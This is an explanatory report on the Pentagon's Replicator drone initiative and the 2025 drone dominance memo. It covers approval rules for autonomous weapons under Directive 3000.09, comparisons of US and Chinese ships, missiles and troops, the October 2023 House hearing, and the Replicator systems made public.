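# Replicator and the 2025 drone dominance memo: Chinese numbers, US speed and the safeguards on autonomous weapons

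## How the Pentagon normally approves a drone or an autonomous weapon

With Replicator and the "drone dominance" memo, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) tried to get large numbers of cheap drones to its forces quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, all "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Her reason was China, whose biggest advantage she considered to be mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, as Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which loosened the rules for buying, testing and operating small drones. He justified it by citing the war in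 Ukraine and the millions of cheap drones that US adversaries collectively make each year, and he did not name China.

The main dates, up to December 2026:

- 28 August 2023: Hicks announces Replicator, with "multiple thousands" of systems due in 18 to 24 months.
- 6 June 2025: President Donald Trump signs an executive order telling the Pentagon to buy low-cost American drones.
- 10 July 2025: Hegseth signs the drone dominance memo. A request to industry for more than 300,000 drones follows, which the Army describes in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. (The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)
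- 5 June 2026: Trump gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and orders a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank.
- 10 June 2026: The Senate Armed Services Committee approves a defense bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
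- 29 June 2026: Hegseth puts most drone programs under a single manager through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager also oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator in 2025.
- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the whole military's drone efforts.
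- 30 November 2026: The officials setting up the command issue their target dates, among them a first operating capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Hicks and Hegseth both wanted speed, but a new weapon must go through a series of approvals, which cause most of the delay. These approvals fall under three kinds of rules, covering purchasing and security, testing and safety, and human control over force. An official can loosen one kind without changing the others. For example, a soldier can get a drone sooner, with less testing, and still be the only one who decides what it hits.

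### Drone sizes, and who picks the target

The Pentagon sorts its uncrewed aircraft into five groups by takeoff weight, operating altitude and speed. It developed the scheme in 2007 and 2008, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on drone categories. Group 1 drones typically weigh less than 20 pounds and normally fly below 1,200 feet, according to C-UAS Hub's *What do the UAS groups mean*. Group 2 goes up to 55 pounds. Group 3 runs from 56 to 1,319 pounds, a range so wide that Hegseth ordered a study of whether to redraw it. Groups 4 and 5 cover everything heavier. Group 4 drones usually fly below 18,000 feet and Group 5 drones well above that, according to the FAA's *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*. The MQ-9 Reaper belongs to Group 5. When Hegseth wrote of "small" drones, he meant Groups 1 and 2.

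Size has nothing to do with who picks the target. On that there are three arrangements.

A person watching a video feed steers a remotely piloted drone all the way to its target. If jamming cuts the radio link, the attack usually fails.

The Pentagon uses the term "semi-autonomous weapon system" for a homing drone, where a person picks the target and software does some or all of the remaining flying. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target), could chase a selected target after losing the data link, though operators flew most of the mission by hand, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators also chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could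 carry on if the signal dropped.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can step in and stop, which the Pentagon calls operator-supervised. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition.

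Whether a weapon counts as homing or autonomous depends on how specific the human choice of target was. A weapon that attacks a particular formation of tanks picked out by an operator is semi-autonomous. If the operator only names a model of tank and lets the drone look for one, the weapon is autonomous under the directive, however crude its software. The same aircraft can fall into either category. Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security.

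Most cheap military drones are remotely piloted or homing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on US policy, lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development" as of March 2026. Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive one, but noted that the Pentagon has never directly ruled out doing so. The special rules for autonomous weapons therefore apply to a small share of the drones that Hicks and Hegseth wanted, while the purchasing and safety rules apply to nearly all of them.

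### Purchasing and security

A hypothetical drone weighs 12 pounds, carries a small explosive charge and homes in on a vehicle that its operator has marked on a screen. It would count as a Group 1, semi-autonomous weapon. It would normally go through about ten steps before reaching a combat unit. The July 2025 memo shortened or removed several of those steps for drones of this size.

The length of the approval process is hard to determine. Hegseth set deadlines for some of the steps but gave no figures for how long those steps had taken before.

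First, one of the services, such as the Army, writes a requirement that states how far the drone must fly, what it must destroy and how much jamming it must survive. For weapons with autonomous functions, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, also assesses the need. This step should stop the services from buying something that no unit can use. It has no fixed time limit, but a detailed requirement can become outdated before the first delivery. Hegseth's memo called for broad minimum requirements and purchases in small lots every few months.

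Next, a "milestone decision authority", usually the service's acquisition chief, decides whether the program may move to its next stage, and a contracting officer signs the contract. They guard against overpaying and against ordering thousands of a design that does not work yet. How long this takes depends heavily on the contracting route. The standard route follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. Faster ones include "other transactions", which are agreements outside most of those rules, and "commercial solutions openings", in which companies pitch products they already have. Since June 2026, the new portfolio manager has been the milestone decision authority for Group 1 to 3 drones, except for the very largest programs, and can direct the services' contracting offices to use any of these routes.

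The supply-chain check covers where a drone's parts come from. Acts of Congress bar the Pentagon from buying drones, or critical parts such as cameras, radios and flight controllers, from China and a few other countries. One worry is that a drone might send data to its maker's government, and another is that the supply could stop in a war. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, created the Blue List, a register of cleared drones, parts and software. A unit that buys from the list does not have to investigate the supply chain. The memo gave the certifying offices 14 days to answer submissions for foreign products and for unfamiliar American ones with complicated supply chains. Because the bans are law, a defense secretary can speed up the check or use the exceptions Congress wrote into it, but cannot abolish it by memo.

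The last security step is the authority to operate, a formal permission to run a piece of software or a connected device. The official who signs it accepts the risk that an enemy could take over the drone through its radio link, or that an infected drone could open a way into Pentagon networks. Everything on the Blue List already has this permission. For anything else, the wait depends on the system and the official. The memo moved the decision for small drones down to colonels and Navy captains.

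### Testing and safety

Airworthiness rules are meant to stop aircraft from falling on people or colliding. Each military department sets its own, along with rules on "material release", the decision that equipment is safe and supportable enough to issue to troops. These approvals ought to take longer for larger aircraft, since a Reaper that loses power is a much bigger problem than a 12-pound drone that does. Hegseth used similar reasoning when he exempted Groups 1 and 2 from these requirements with few exceptions, writing that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". In two minor approvals at this stage, radio specialists clear the drone's frequencies so that it does not jam friendly equipment, and other specialists certify the batteries, which can catch fire. The memo's target for certifying batteries is a week.

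In operational testing, the military services have ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions. A drone that flies well for its maker's engineers on a calm test range may fail when a tired young soldier flies it under jamming. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official separate from the buyers, approves the test plans for the largest programs and any others under that office's oversight. Directive 3000.09 requires operational testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whichever contract route the Pentagon used to buy it, so the imaginary drone needs it even though it is cheap. The portfolio manager now oversees operational testing for the smaller groups, decides when a drone is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding.

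Time pressure is also hardest to relieve in testing. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that armies want to retrain a drone's software on fresh battlefield data, and that testing the result can take longer than developing the next version. Small changes in training data can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict, so a test of one version proves little about the next. The paper proposes putting legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. This would probably catch some defects earlier, but it would not shorten the tests themselves, and Wood and Hamilton concede that it is not a complete solution.

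Before anyone arms a drone with an explosive charge, a service's weapons board, made up of safety specialists, also has to approve it. The board checks whether the charge could go off in storage, in a backpack or at launch. Hegseth gave the boards 30 days to respond to requests for small drones. The deadline suggests that they had been taking longer, though the memo doesn't specify how much longer.

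### Human control over force

Every new weapon, including one that a person flies, goes through a legal review. Wood and Hamilton date the practice to 1974, and a Pentagon directive on acquisition now requires it. Military lawyers ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. They would reject, for example, one that nobody can aim at a military target. The imaginary drone should pass with little trouble, since it is legally close to a guided missile. The directives set no time limit for the review.

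Operator training serves both safety and human control. Until July 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs set minimum standards for drone operators across all the services. Hegseth then let each military department set its own standards for small drones. Training time depends on the drone and the mission. The basic danger is that an operator crashes the drone or hits the wrong vehicle. With homing software, an operator may also not understand what the drone will do after the link drops. For that reason Directive 3000.09 separately requires the services to certify that operators of such weapons know the system well enough to exercise judgment over the use of force.

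The imaginary drone is now ready for its unit. It never needed the final step, senior review, because its operator picks the target.

But if the maker offers a software update that lets the drone search a few square miles and attack any vehicle of a certain type, the drone legally becomes an autonomous weapon, even though its airframe, charge and price stay the same. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must then approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They are trying to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders never meant to hit. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised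 weapons that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, its release, carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described this review as more than the testing and oversight that all weapons get. The Congressional Research Service states explicitly that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not oblige a person to approve each strike. Officials sometimes blur this distinction. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

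The directive sets no deadline for senior review, and there is very little experience from which to judge how long one takes. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. In August 2023, the month of Hicks's announcement, another official told the outlet that the process had started but would not give details because they were classified.

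## Replicator's announcement in 2023 and the count of Chinese ships, missiles and troops

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at a defense industry conference in Washington. Her speech was titled "The Urgency to Innovate", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023). Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023) covers it in more detail.

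She started with China's advantage in mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The Washington Examiner mistook this for a list of what the US planned to build. She said American forces still benefit from weapons that are large, expensive and few, but have been too slow to add ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". Cheap uncrewed systems, she argued, put fewer people in danger, and engineers can improve them with much shorter lead times. The US would therefore counter the mass of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, with mass of its own that is harder to plan for and harder to hit. She promised multiple thousands of systems in 18 to 24 months, a deadline between late February and late August 2025. She wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and decide against it.

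In the speech, she also cited Ukraine as proof that the idea could work. Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* reports her saying that the war had shown how decisive commercial technology could be.

In the passages that these outlets and Klare quoted, Hicks gave no figure for Chinese ships, missiles or troops. She gave no count of Chinese drones either, and drones were not on her list of three. So she proposed thousands of American drones as an answer to Chinese ships, missiles and people, and not as an answer to a Chinese drone fleet. (How many drones China has and can make is a separate question, with much weaker evidence.)

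Her own number came mainly from what companies could build in the time available, not from a count of Chinese forces. *Move Fast and Scale*, which Hicks wrote almost three years later with Aaron Sherman, who had been her speechwriter, describes how her staff arrived at it. In the summer of 2023 a small team looked at which uncrewed systems the military services had already funded or put into their 2024 budget request, and asked which of them could be ready within two years. That review shaped the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains". Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war with China, had also asked for such systems. If anyone calculated how many drones it takes to offset a given number of Chinese ships, the result may be in the classified white paper that Hicks circulated before the speech.

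### Money, secrecy and responsibility

On 6 September 2023, Hicks gave a second speech, which she and Sherman describe as the other half of the first. They had cut much of the Replicator material from the August draft because the draft was getting too long.

The Pentagon's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) lists the systems Hicks described as possibilities: solar-powered pods of sensors floating at sea, ground robots carrying supplies or scouting ahead, satellites launched scores at a time, and flocks of aircraft. Several of these would carry no weapons. Klare pointed out that the first purchases would come from the services' existing programs. One candidate was the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, a jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The service had requested $392 million for it in the 2024 budget but had no production plans yet. It is hard to see how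 such a program could have produced thousands of drones by 2025.

Hicks promised that Replicator would need no new money in fiscal 2024, no new bureaucracy and no new legal authorities. She had little choice, because in July the Senate Appropriations Committee had objected in writing to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the normal budget cycle. Her team expected to spend about $500 million in the first year, out of existing budget lines or money moved with Congress's permission, and to add another $500 million in the 2025 budget. If "multiple thousands" meant 3,000 systems, the $1 billion total works out at about $330,000 each, far more than a hobby drone costs.

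In August, Hicks had said that the Pentagon would be "cagey" about details, especially toward China. Hicks and Sherman defend this secrecy by arguing that a public goal and deadline could deter the PLA, while details would help it steal designs and prepare defenses. Chinese state television showed its interest within days of the August speech, running a segment on Replicator in which a newscaster stood next to a hologram of Hicks. She also kept the plan from most of the Pentagon until the last moment so that nobody could weaken it, and she announced it before anyone had chosen a single system. As a result, neither Congress nor the public could compare the plan with the threat it was supposed to meet.

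She spoke briefly about the responsible use of autonomy, saying "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. She added that the military had long experience putting autonomy into weapons and that its policy was clear.

Hicks could have kept that assurance and still fielded autonomous weapons, because a commander is responsible for what such a weapon hits even if no person chose the target. Fourteen civil society groups noticed this gap and asked her and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to make clear that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons. Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program Intent* reproduces their letter. Some people in the industry had more practical doubts. Klare reported that Brett Darcey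 of Shield AI, a drone maker, told reporters it was "dangerous" to write the software for the Air Force's combat drone before the aircraft existed.

### The three counts

Pentagon officials continued to treat China's numerical lead as fact. Garamone (2023), in *Hicks*, a news item the department published that November, stated that China has more ships, missiles and forces than the United States. Readers can check this claim against the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military.

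The latest edition when Hicks spoke was from November 2022. The next two came out on 19 October 2023 and in December 2024. The Chinese figures below are the Pentagon's estimates from those three editions, and the American figures are approximate totals for 2023.

| | China, 2022 edition | China, 2023 edition | China, 2024 edition | United States, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warships and submarines | about 340 | over 370 | over 370 | about 290 |
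| Active personnel | about 2 million | about 2 million | about 2 million | about 1.3 million |
| Short-range ballistic missiles (up to 1,000 km) | 600 or more | 1,000 | 900 | stock not public |
| Medium-range ballistic missiles (1,000 to 3,000 km) | 500 or more | 1,000 | 1,300 | none |
| Intermediate-range ballistic missiles (3,000 to 5,500 km) | 250 or more | 500 | 500 | none |
| Ground-launched cruise missiles | about 300 | 300 | 400 | a first battery |
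| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (over 5,500 km) | 300 | 350 | 400 | 400 |

On a simple count, Hicks was right about ships and people, and also about missiles if one counts only those fired from the ground. The missile comparison depends heavily on that condition, as the ship comparison does on which vessels are counted.

### Ships, by number, weight and launch cells

On the figures available in August 2023, China had about 340 ships and the United States had 290, a Chinese lead of 17 percent. Two months later the lead was 28 percent. Both totals include submarines, landing ships and larger supply ships, but the Chinese total leaves out about 85 small missile boats.

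Ship counts can mislead because an aircraft carrier and a corvette (a small coastal warship) each count as one. The table below covers the main classes of surface warship in service with the two navies around the end of 2023 and gives three totals for each side. Tonnage is the weight of a fully loaded ship. A launch cell is a tube in the deck that holds a missile ready to fire, so the number of cells limits how many large missiles a ship can fire before returning to port. The ship sizes are rounded, and some of the Chinese ship numbers could be off by a few.

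| Class | Ships | Tons per ship | Total tons | Cells per ship | Total cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aircraft carriers | 11 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| US Ticonderoga cruisers | 13 | 9,800 | 127,000 | 122 | 1,586 |
| US Arleigh Burke destroyers | 73 | 9,200 | 672,000 | 90 or 96 | 6,840 |
| US littoral combat ships | 23 | 3,300 | 76,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **United States** | **120** | | **1,975,000** | | **8,426** |
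| Chinese aircraft carriers | 2 | 63,000 | 126,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 055 cruisers | 8 | 12,500 | 100,000 | 112 | 896 |
| Type 052D destroyers | 25 | 7,500 | 188,000 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Type 052C destroyers | 6 | 7,000 | 42,000 | 48 | 288 |
| Type 054A frigates | 35 | 4,000 | 140,000 | 32 | 1,120 |
| Type 056A corvettes | 50 | 1,500 | 75,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **China** | **126** | | **671,000** | | **3,904** |

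The two navies have almost the same number of ships in these classes, but the American ships weigh about three times as much in total and have more than twice as many launch cells. China's 50 corvettes together weigh less than one American carrier.

The table leaves out submarines, landing ships, supply ships and some older Chinese destroyers and frigates. Including the older ships would widen China's lead in numbers but add little weight. Including American submarines would add more than a thousand cells to the US total.

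The right measure depends on what the ships are for. The number of ships matters to a navy that wants to be in many places at once or expects to lose some. Weight roughly indicates how far ships can travel and how long they can stay there, which matters more to the US because its navy has to cross an ocean. But 11 carriers make up more than half of the American tonnage in the table, so losing one would remove over 5 percent of the total. Launch cells are probably the best of the three measures for comparing how much two fleets could fire at each other on the first day. The number of cells still differs from the number of missiles, because one American cell can hold four small air-defense missiles or a single large one, and some cells go to sea empty.

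Hicks was making an argument about losses, so her use of the simple count is defensible, but that count overstates how far ahead China was at sea in 2023.

The gap in quality is also shrinking. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's report on China's military projected 435 Chinese ships by 2030. The latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. It projects that China will add six carriers by 2035 for a total of nine, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, while US law requires the Navy to keep at least 11. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's calculation that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the US does.

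### Missiles

China's lead is clearest in ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. This is largely because a treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) from possessing them from 1987 to 2019. China never signed the treaty and built well over a thousand. The US Army received its first battery of new Typhon launchers in December 2022. The battery has four launchers that hold four missiles each.

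The latest edition gives the ranges of China's conventional missiles. The DF-11, DF-15 and DF-16 reach 300 to 1,000 kilometers, enough to hit Taiwan. The DF-17 and DF-21 reach 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, which covers the American bases in Japan. The DF-26 reaches 3,000 to 4,000 kilometers, enough to hit Guam, and the Pentagon lists it for use against ships as well as targets on land. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China and, "in sufficient volume", could seriously disrupt US operations. Volume matters because air defenses can stop a few missiles but run out of interceptors against hundreds.

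However, the US keeps most of its long-range conventional missiles on ships, submarines and bombers. It owns thousands of Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles but does not publish its current stocks, so nobody outside government can say with confidence which country has more missiles in total. The public evidence is not enough to support Garamone's unqualified version of the claim.

The estimates of Chinese stocks are also uncertain. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the estimate for medium-range missiles doubled from at least 500 to 1,000. China was producing missiles, but the 2022 figure was only a minimum, and part of the increase probably comes from a revised estimate rather than new production. The difference between the two figures is therefore an unreliable measure of a year's growth.

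### People

The PLA has about 2 million people on active duty and the US about 1.3 million. Troop numbers, the third item on Hicks's list, fit her argument least well, at least for a war over Taiwan. Chinese soldiers would have to cross about 100 miles of water, and the number of landing ships and aircraft would limit how many could cross at once.

Troop numbers would matter more in a long war. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Congress in October 2023 that losses on the scale of Ukraine's would leave the US Army unable to fight within months. Machines that can take some of those losses would help the Army keep fighting, whatever the size of the PLA.

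A count of ships and soldiers also leaves out the condition of the force. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists the widespread removal of Chinese generals and admirals among the main revelations of the latest edition, along with a naval vessel that sank at its pier. It's hard to know how much a purge of commanders reduces fighting power.

### How geography changes the comparison

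Global totals are a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, because the island is close to China and across the Pacific from the US.

According to the Pentagon, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Taiwan, has three army groups, two air force bases, two destroyer flotillas, four frigate flotillas, two submarine flotillas, a flotilla of landing ships and a missile base. China also keeps much of its conventional missile force there. The Southern Theater Command would support it with an aircraft carrier, two more missile bases and additional destroyers, frigates and submarines. According to the Pentagon's 2022 and 2023 reports, more than 400,000 of China's roughly one million army troops were in the area facing Taiwan. Taiwan's army had about 90,000 troops.

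The US Seventh Fleet, which covers the western Pacific, usually has 50 to 70 ships and submarines. If China could send only half of its 370 ships to sea, it would have about 185, or three for every American one, assuming a typical US count of 60. That is a much bigger advantage than its 28 percent lead worldwide.

Launch cells show the effect even more clearly. If a third of the American cells in the table above were in the western Pacific when a war began, the US would have about 2,800 there. If two thirds of the Chinese cells were available, China would have about 2,600, and an overall US lead of more than two to one would have shrunk to almost nothing. If all the Chinese cells were available, China would be ahead by more than a thousand. These fractions are illustrative, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. A destroyer leaving San Diego at 20 knots would need about two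 weeks to reach Taiwan.

The US Navy also cannot yet routinely reload launch cells at sea, so a ship that has fired its missiles has to sail to a port such as Guam or Yokosuka in Japan, both within range of the missiles described above. Chinese ships would be close to their home ports, although American missiles could reach those ports too.

China also concentrates forces around Taiwan in peacetime. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese navy had five to nine ships around Taiwan on 27 percent of days in 2022, 46 percent in 2023 and about 75 percent in 2024. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone (the area in which Taiwan asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves) about 2,771 times in 2024, up from 1,703 in 2023. During one exercise in May 2024, about 20 navy ships and seven coast guard ships were around the island. With forces already in place, China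 would need less time to turn a drill into a blockade, and the US would have less warning.

The local concentration of Chinese forces is therefore a much better reason for Replicator than the global totals. The US cannot move its shipyards closer to Taiwan, but it can store drones in or near Taiwan in advance. At the House hearing in October 2023, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, named the Philippine island of Luzon, the southern Japanese islands and Taiwan as possible sites.

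The comparison so far leaves out US allies such as Japan, which has a large modern navy. Representative Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the hearing, said partners are the logical answer for a country that cannot match the PLA one for one. However, adding allied forces to the count would not establish whether those allies would fight.

### The House hearing of October 2023

Gallagher held the hearing on 19 October 2023, the same day the Pentagon released its new estimate of over 370 Chinese ships. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), shows that members of both parties liked the aim of Replicator but knew very little about it. Gallagher complained that Congress, industry and the public still had no details almost two months after the first speech.

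He wanted to know what Replicator was and whether it could work, but his main worry was money. He asked why the Pentagon, if it was going to run an 18-month crash program, would not use it to build more of the long-range missiles that commanders already knew they needed. Factories were still making several of these at the minimum rate. Replicator had no new money, so its funding had to come from other programs, and he feared it would come from missiles.

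The three witnesses agreed that the danger was real. Clark said money for munitions is among the easiest to move, which makes it a natural target. He would have accepted the trade on a small scale, giving up perhaps three to six missiles to get the drones started. Scharre opposed the trade and preferred to take the money from ground forces and short-range combat aircraft, which would matter less in a war with China. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, also a think tank, supported Gallagher's bill to use defense money that would otherwise expire at the end of the year. By Gallagher's figures, the Pentagon had lost $127 billion of buying power this way over a decade.

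Clark was the only witness who rejected the argument from mass itself. He told the committee that the US would lose a race to match China's mass, because China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets for less than it would cost the US to hit them. He wanted drones that would let American commanders fight in ways the PLA had not planned for, for example by slowing an invasion fleet while missiles sank it. He also noted that the Defense Innovation Unit was going to buy the vehicles and hand them to the services, which have a poor record of making their equipment work together, a weakness that would not show up in a count of drones.

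Scharre took the opposite view on mass and considered Replicator necessary, because the US military had spent decades paying more and more for fewer and fewer ships and aircraft. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them, and the US had no way to replace drones at that rate.

Some of this disagreement is about emphasis. Hicks had also spoken of systems that would be harder to plan for, and she and Sherman later wrote that she never believed mass alone would be enough. But Clark's objection about cost still stands. Replicator would only improve the balance if each drone cost the US less than it cost China to defeat it, and Hicks offered no public estimate of either. (Researchers have since used war games to study whether cheap drones would help in a war over Taiwan.)

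Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who was his party's senior member on the panel, asked whether announcing the program might already deter China. Clark thought it would somewhat, by reducing Chinese confidence in an invasion, but that the effect would fade unless real systems followed. Scharre recommended public demonstrations. He knew the PLA was watching because an earlier American test with a hundred drones had prompted a similar Chinese one.

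Khanna also asked about parts from China. Greenwalt had spoken to drone makers who wanted to expand and found that much of their supply chain came from outside the US and its allies. Gallagher cited a trade association's estimate that Chinese drones made up more than 90 percent of the consumer market, but nobody at the hearing gave a figure for drones in the PLA.

All three witnesses doubted that the Pentagon could move fast enough by its usual methods. Scharre said a major program takes 11 years on average from its start to its first usable equipment, and Greenwalt said getting a decision and the money to begin adds almost eight more. Greenwalt thought Replicator would probably fail unless officials took it outside the normal buying and budgeting rules. Congress had already created faster routes, such as "other transactions", but the department had seldom used them for large orders. Seth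 Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine was doing. Scharre replied that it would not do so on any current timeline, because Ukraine was fielding tens of thousands of drones and Replicator's target was lower.

Safeguards received much less attention than speed. Clark warned that the revised rules on autonomous weapons would require complicated control systems so that commanders and operators could decide whether a drone should use lethal force. He expected the software work to continue after the drones reached their units.

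In written questions after the hearing, Representative Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked whether the Pentagon could fully test thousands of drones within two years. Clark answered yes, but wrote that testing could be the hardest part of fielding them, because troops would keep changing how they used the drones and no test could cover every case. He proposed running most of the tests in computer simulations and using live trials to check that the simulations were accurate. This would save a lot of time if the simulations were good, but it is not obvious how anyone would know that for a new drone facing Chinese jamming, which nobody had flown against in a war.

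Khanna asked what the committee should expect to see a year later if Replicator was working. Greenwalt wanted troops to have enough equipment to make a difference and to be suggesting improvements already. Clark would judge the program by how often the Pentagon tried out prototypes, and he thought one or two exercises a year would be a sign of failure. Scharre wanted soldiers and developers to work together closely enough to find out what the drones were good for.

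## What Replicator bought, tested and delivered

### Choosing systems in three months

Hicks and Sherman estimate that the Pentagon can take one to two years to identify a need, confirm it and pick a product that meets it, mostly because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff had about three months to do the same, from a first high-level meeting in late September 2023 to a decision in December.

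Hicks chaired that meeting with Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their steering group met every quarter, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated the work between meetings. DIU's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) describes the selection process. Officials asked Indo-Pacific Command which missions needed drones, and the services nominated systems they were already developing. The team then compared the nominees against a set of criteria and chose which to speed up.

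Most of the time savings came from running approvals side by side. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military department confirm one after another that a product meets an approved need, and passing a memo between them can take weeks. For Replicator, the same officials settled this on one secure call. Meanwhile, other staff worked out how many drones each factory could make, what they would cost and which existing contracts the Pentagon could use to order them. Hicks approved the first batch, or "tranche", shortly before Christmas.

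The services made most of the purchases. DIU contributed by bringing in companies that the services were not yet buying from, through commercial solutions openings. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies for Replicator and given contracts to over 30, three quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors.

Replicator therefore mixed purchases with very different risks. Aditi Kumar, who was DIU's deputy director, explained why at a think tank event in August 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Some of the money went to products that were ready for larger orders. The rest went to new products that might not work out, from companies that might not reach hundreds or thousands of units in time. Her team accepted that this riskier spending might not help meet the deadline, because it also wanted new companies to build up their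 factories.

Officials waited until May 2024 to announce any of the first tranche. They used part of the delay to check each supplier's cyber defenses before naming it, since Chinese hackers would presumably target it. They lost more time writing rules on what to keep secret, after discovering that DIU had no authority to classify anything and a different Pentagon office had to issue the rules.

### The systems made public

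Hicks approved a second tranche in the summer of 2024, and the Pentagon announced parts of it that November. The table lists the Replicator systems that officials have confirmed or reporters have identified. It draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) and the Brookings event. The entry for the underwater drone comes from a press report that the Service cites. The drone interceptor belongs to Replicator's second phase, which is separate from both tranches and covers defenses against small drones. The Pentagon announced that phase's first purchase in January 2026.

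| System | Maker | What it does | How it is controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition for use against vehicles | An operator picks the target |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps | Can fly the mission alone; an operator picks the target |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small reconnaissance helicopter | An operator sets the mission |
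| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Reconnaissance quadcopter | An operator sets the mission |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Underwater drone | Steers itself while submerged |
| DroneHunter F700 | Fortem Technologies | Catches hostile drones in a net | Follows its target by radar |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Several companies | Prototype for a cheaper long-range missile | Not public |
| Uncrewed boats | Not officially named | Scouting and attack at sea | Remote control or autonomous |

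The Pentagon also hired seven companies to write software for the drones. Some of it would keep the drones in contact under jamming, and some would let one commander direct many machines of different types. Hicks and Sherman consider this software the most notable part of the second tranche.

Both loitering munitions count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target. The official label for Replicator's purchases, "all-domain attritable autonomous systems", mostly refers to machines that can navigate by themselves. But the Pentagon has kept other Replicator systems secret, and the public record does not show whether any of them needed a senior review.

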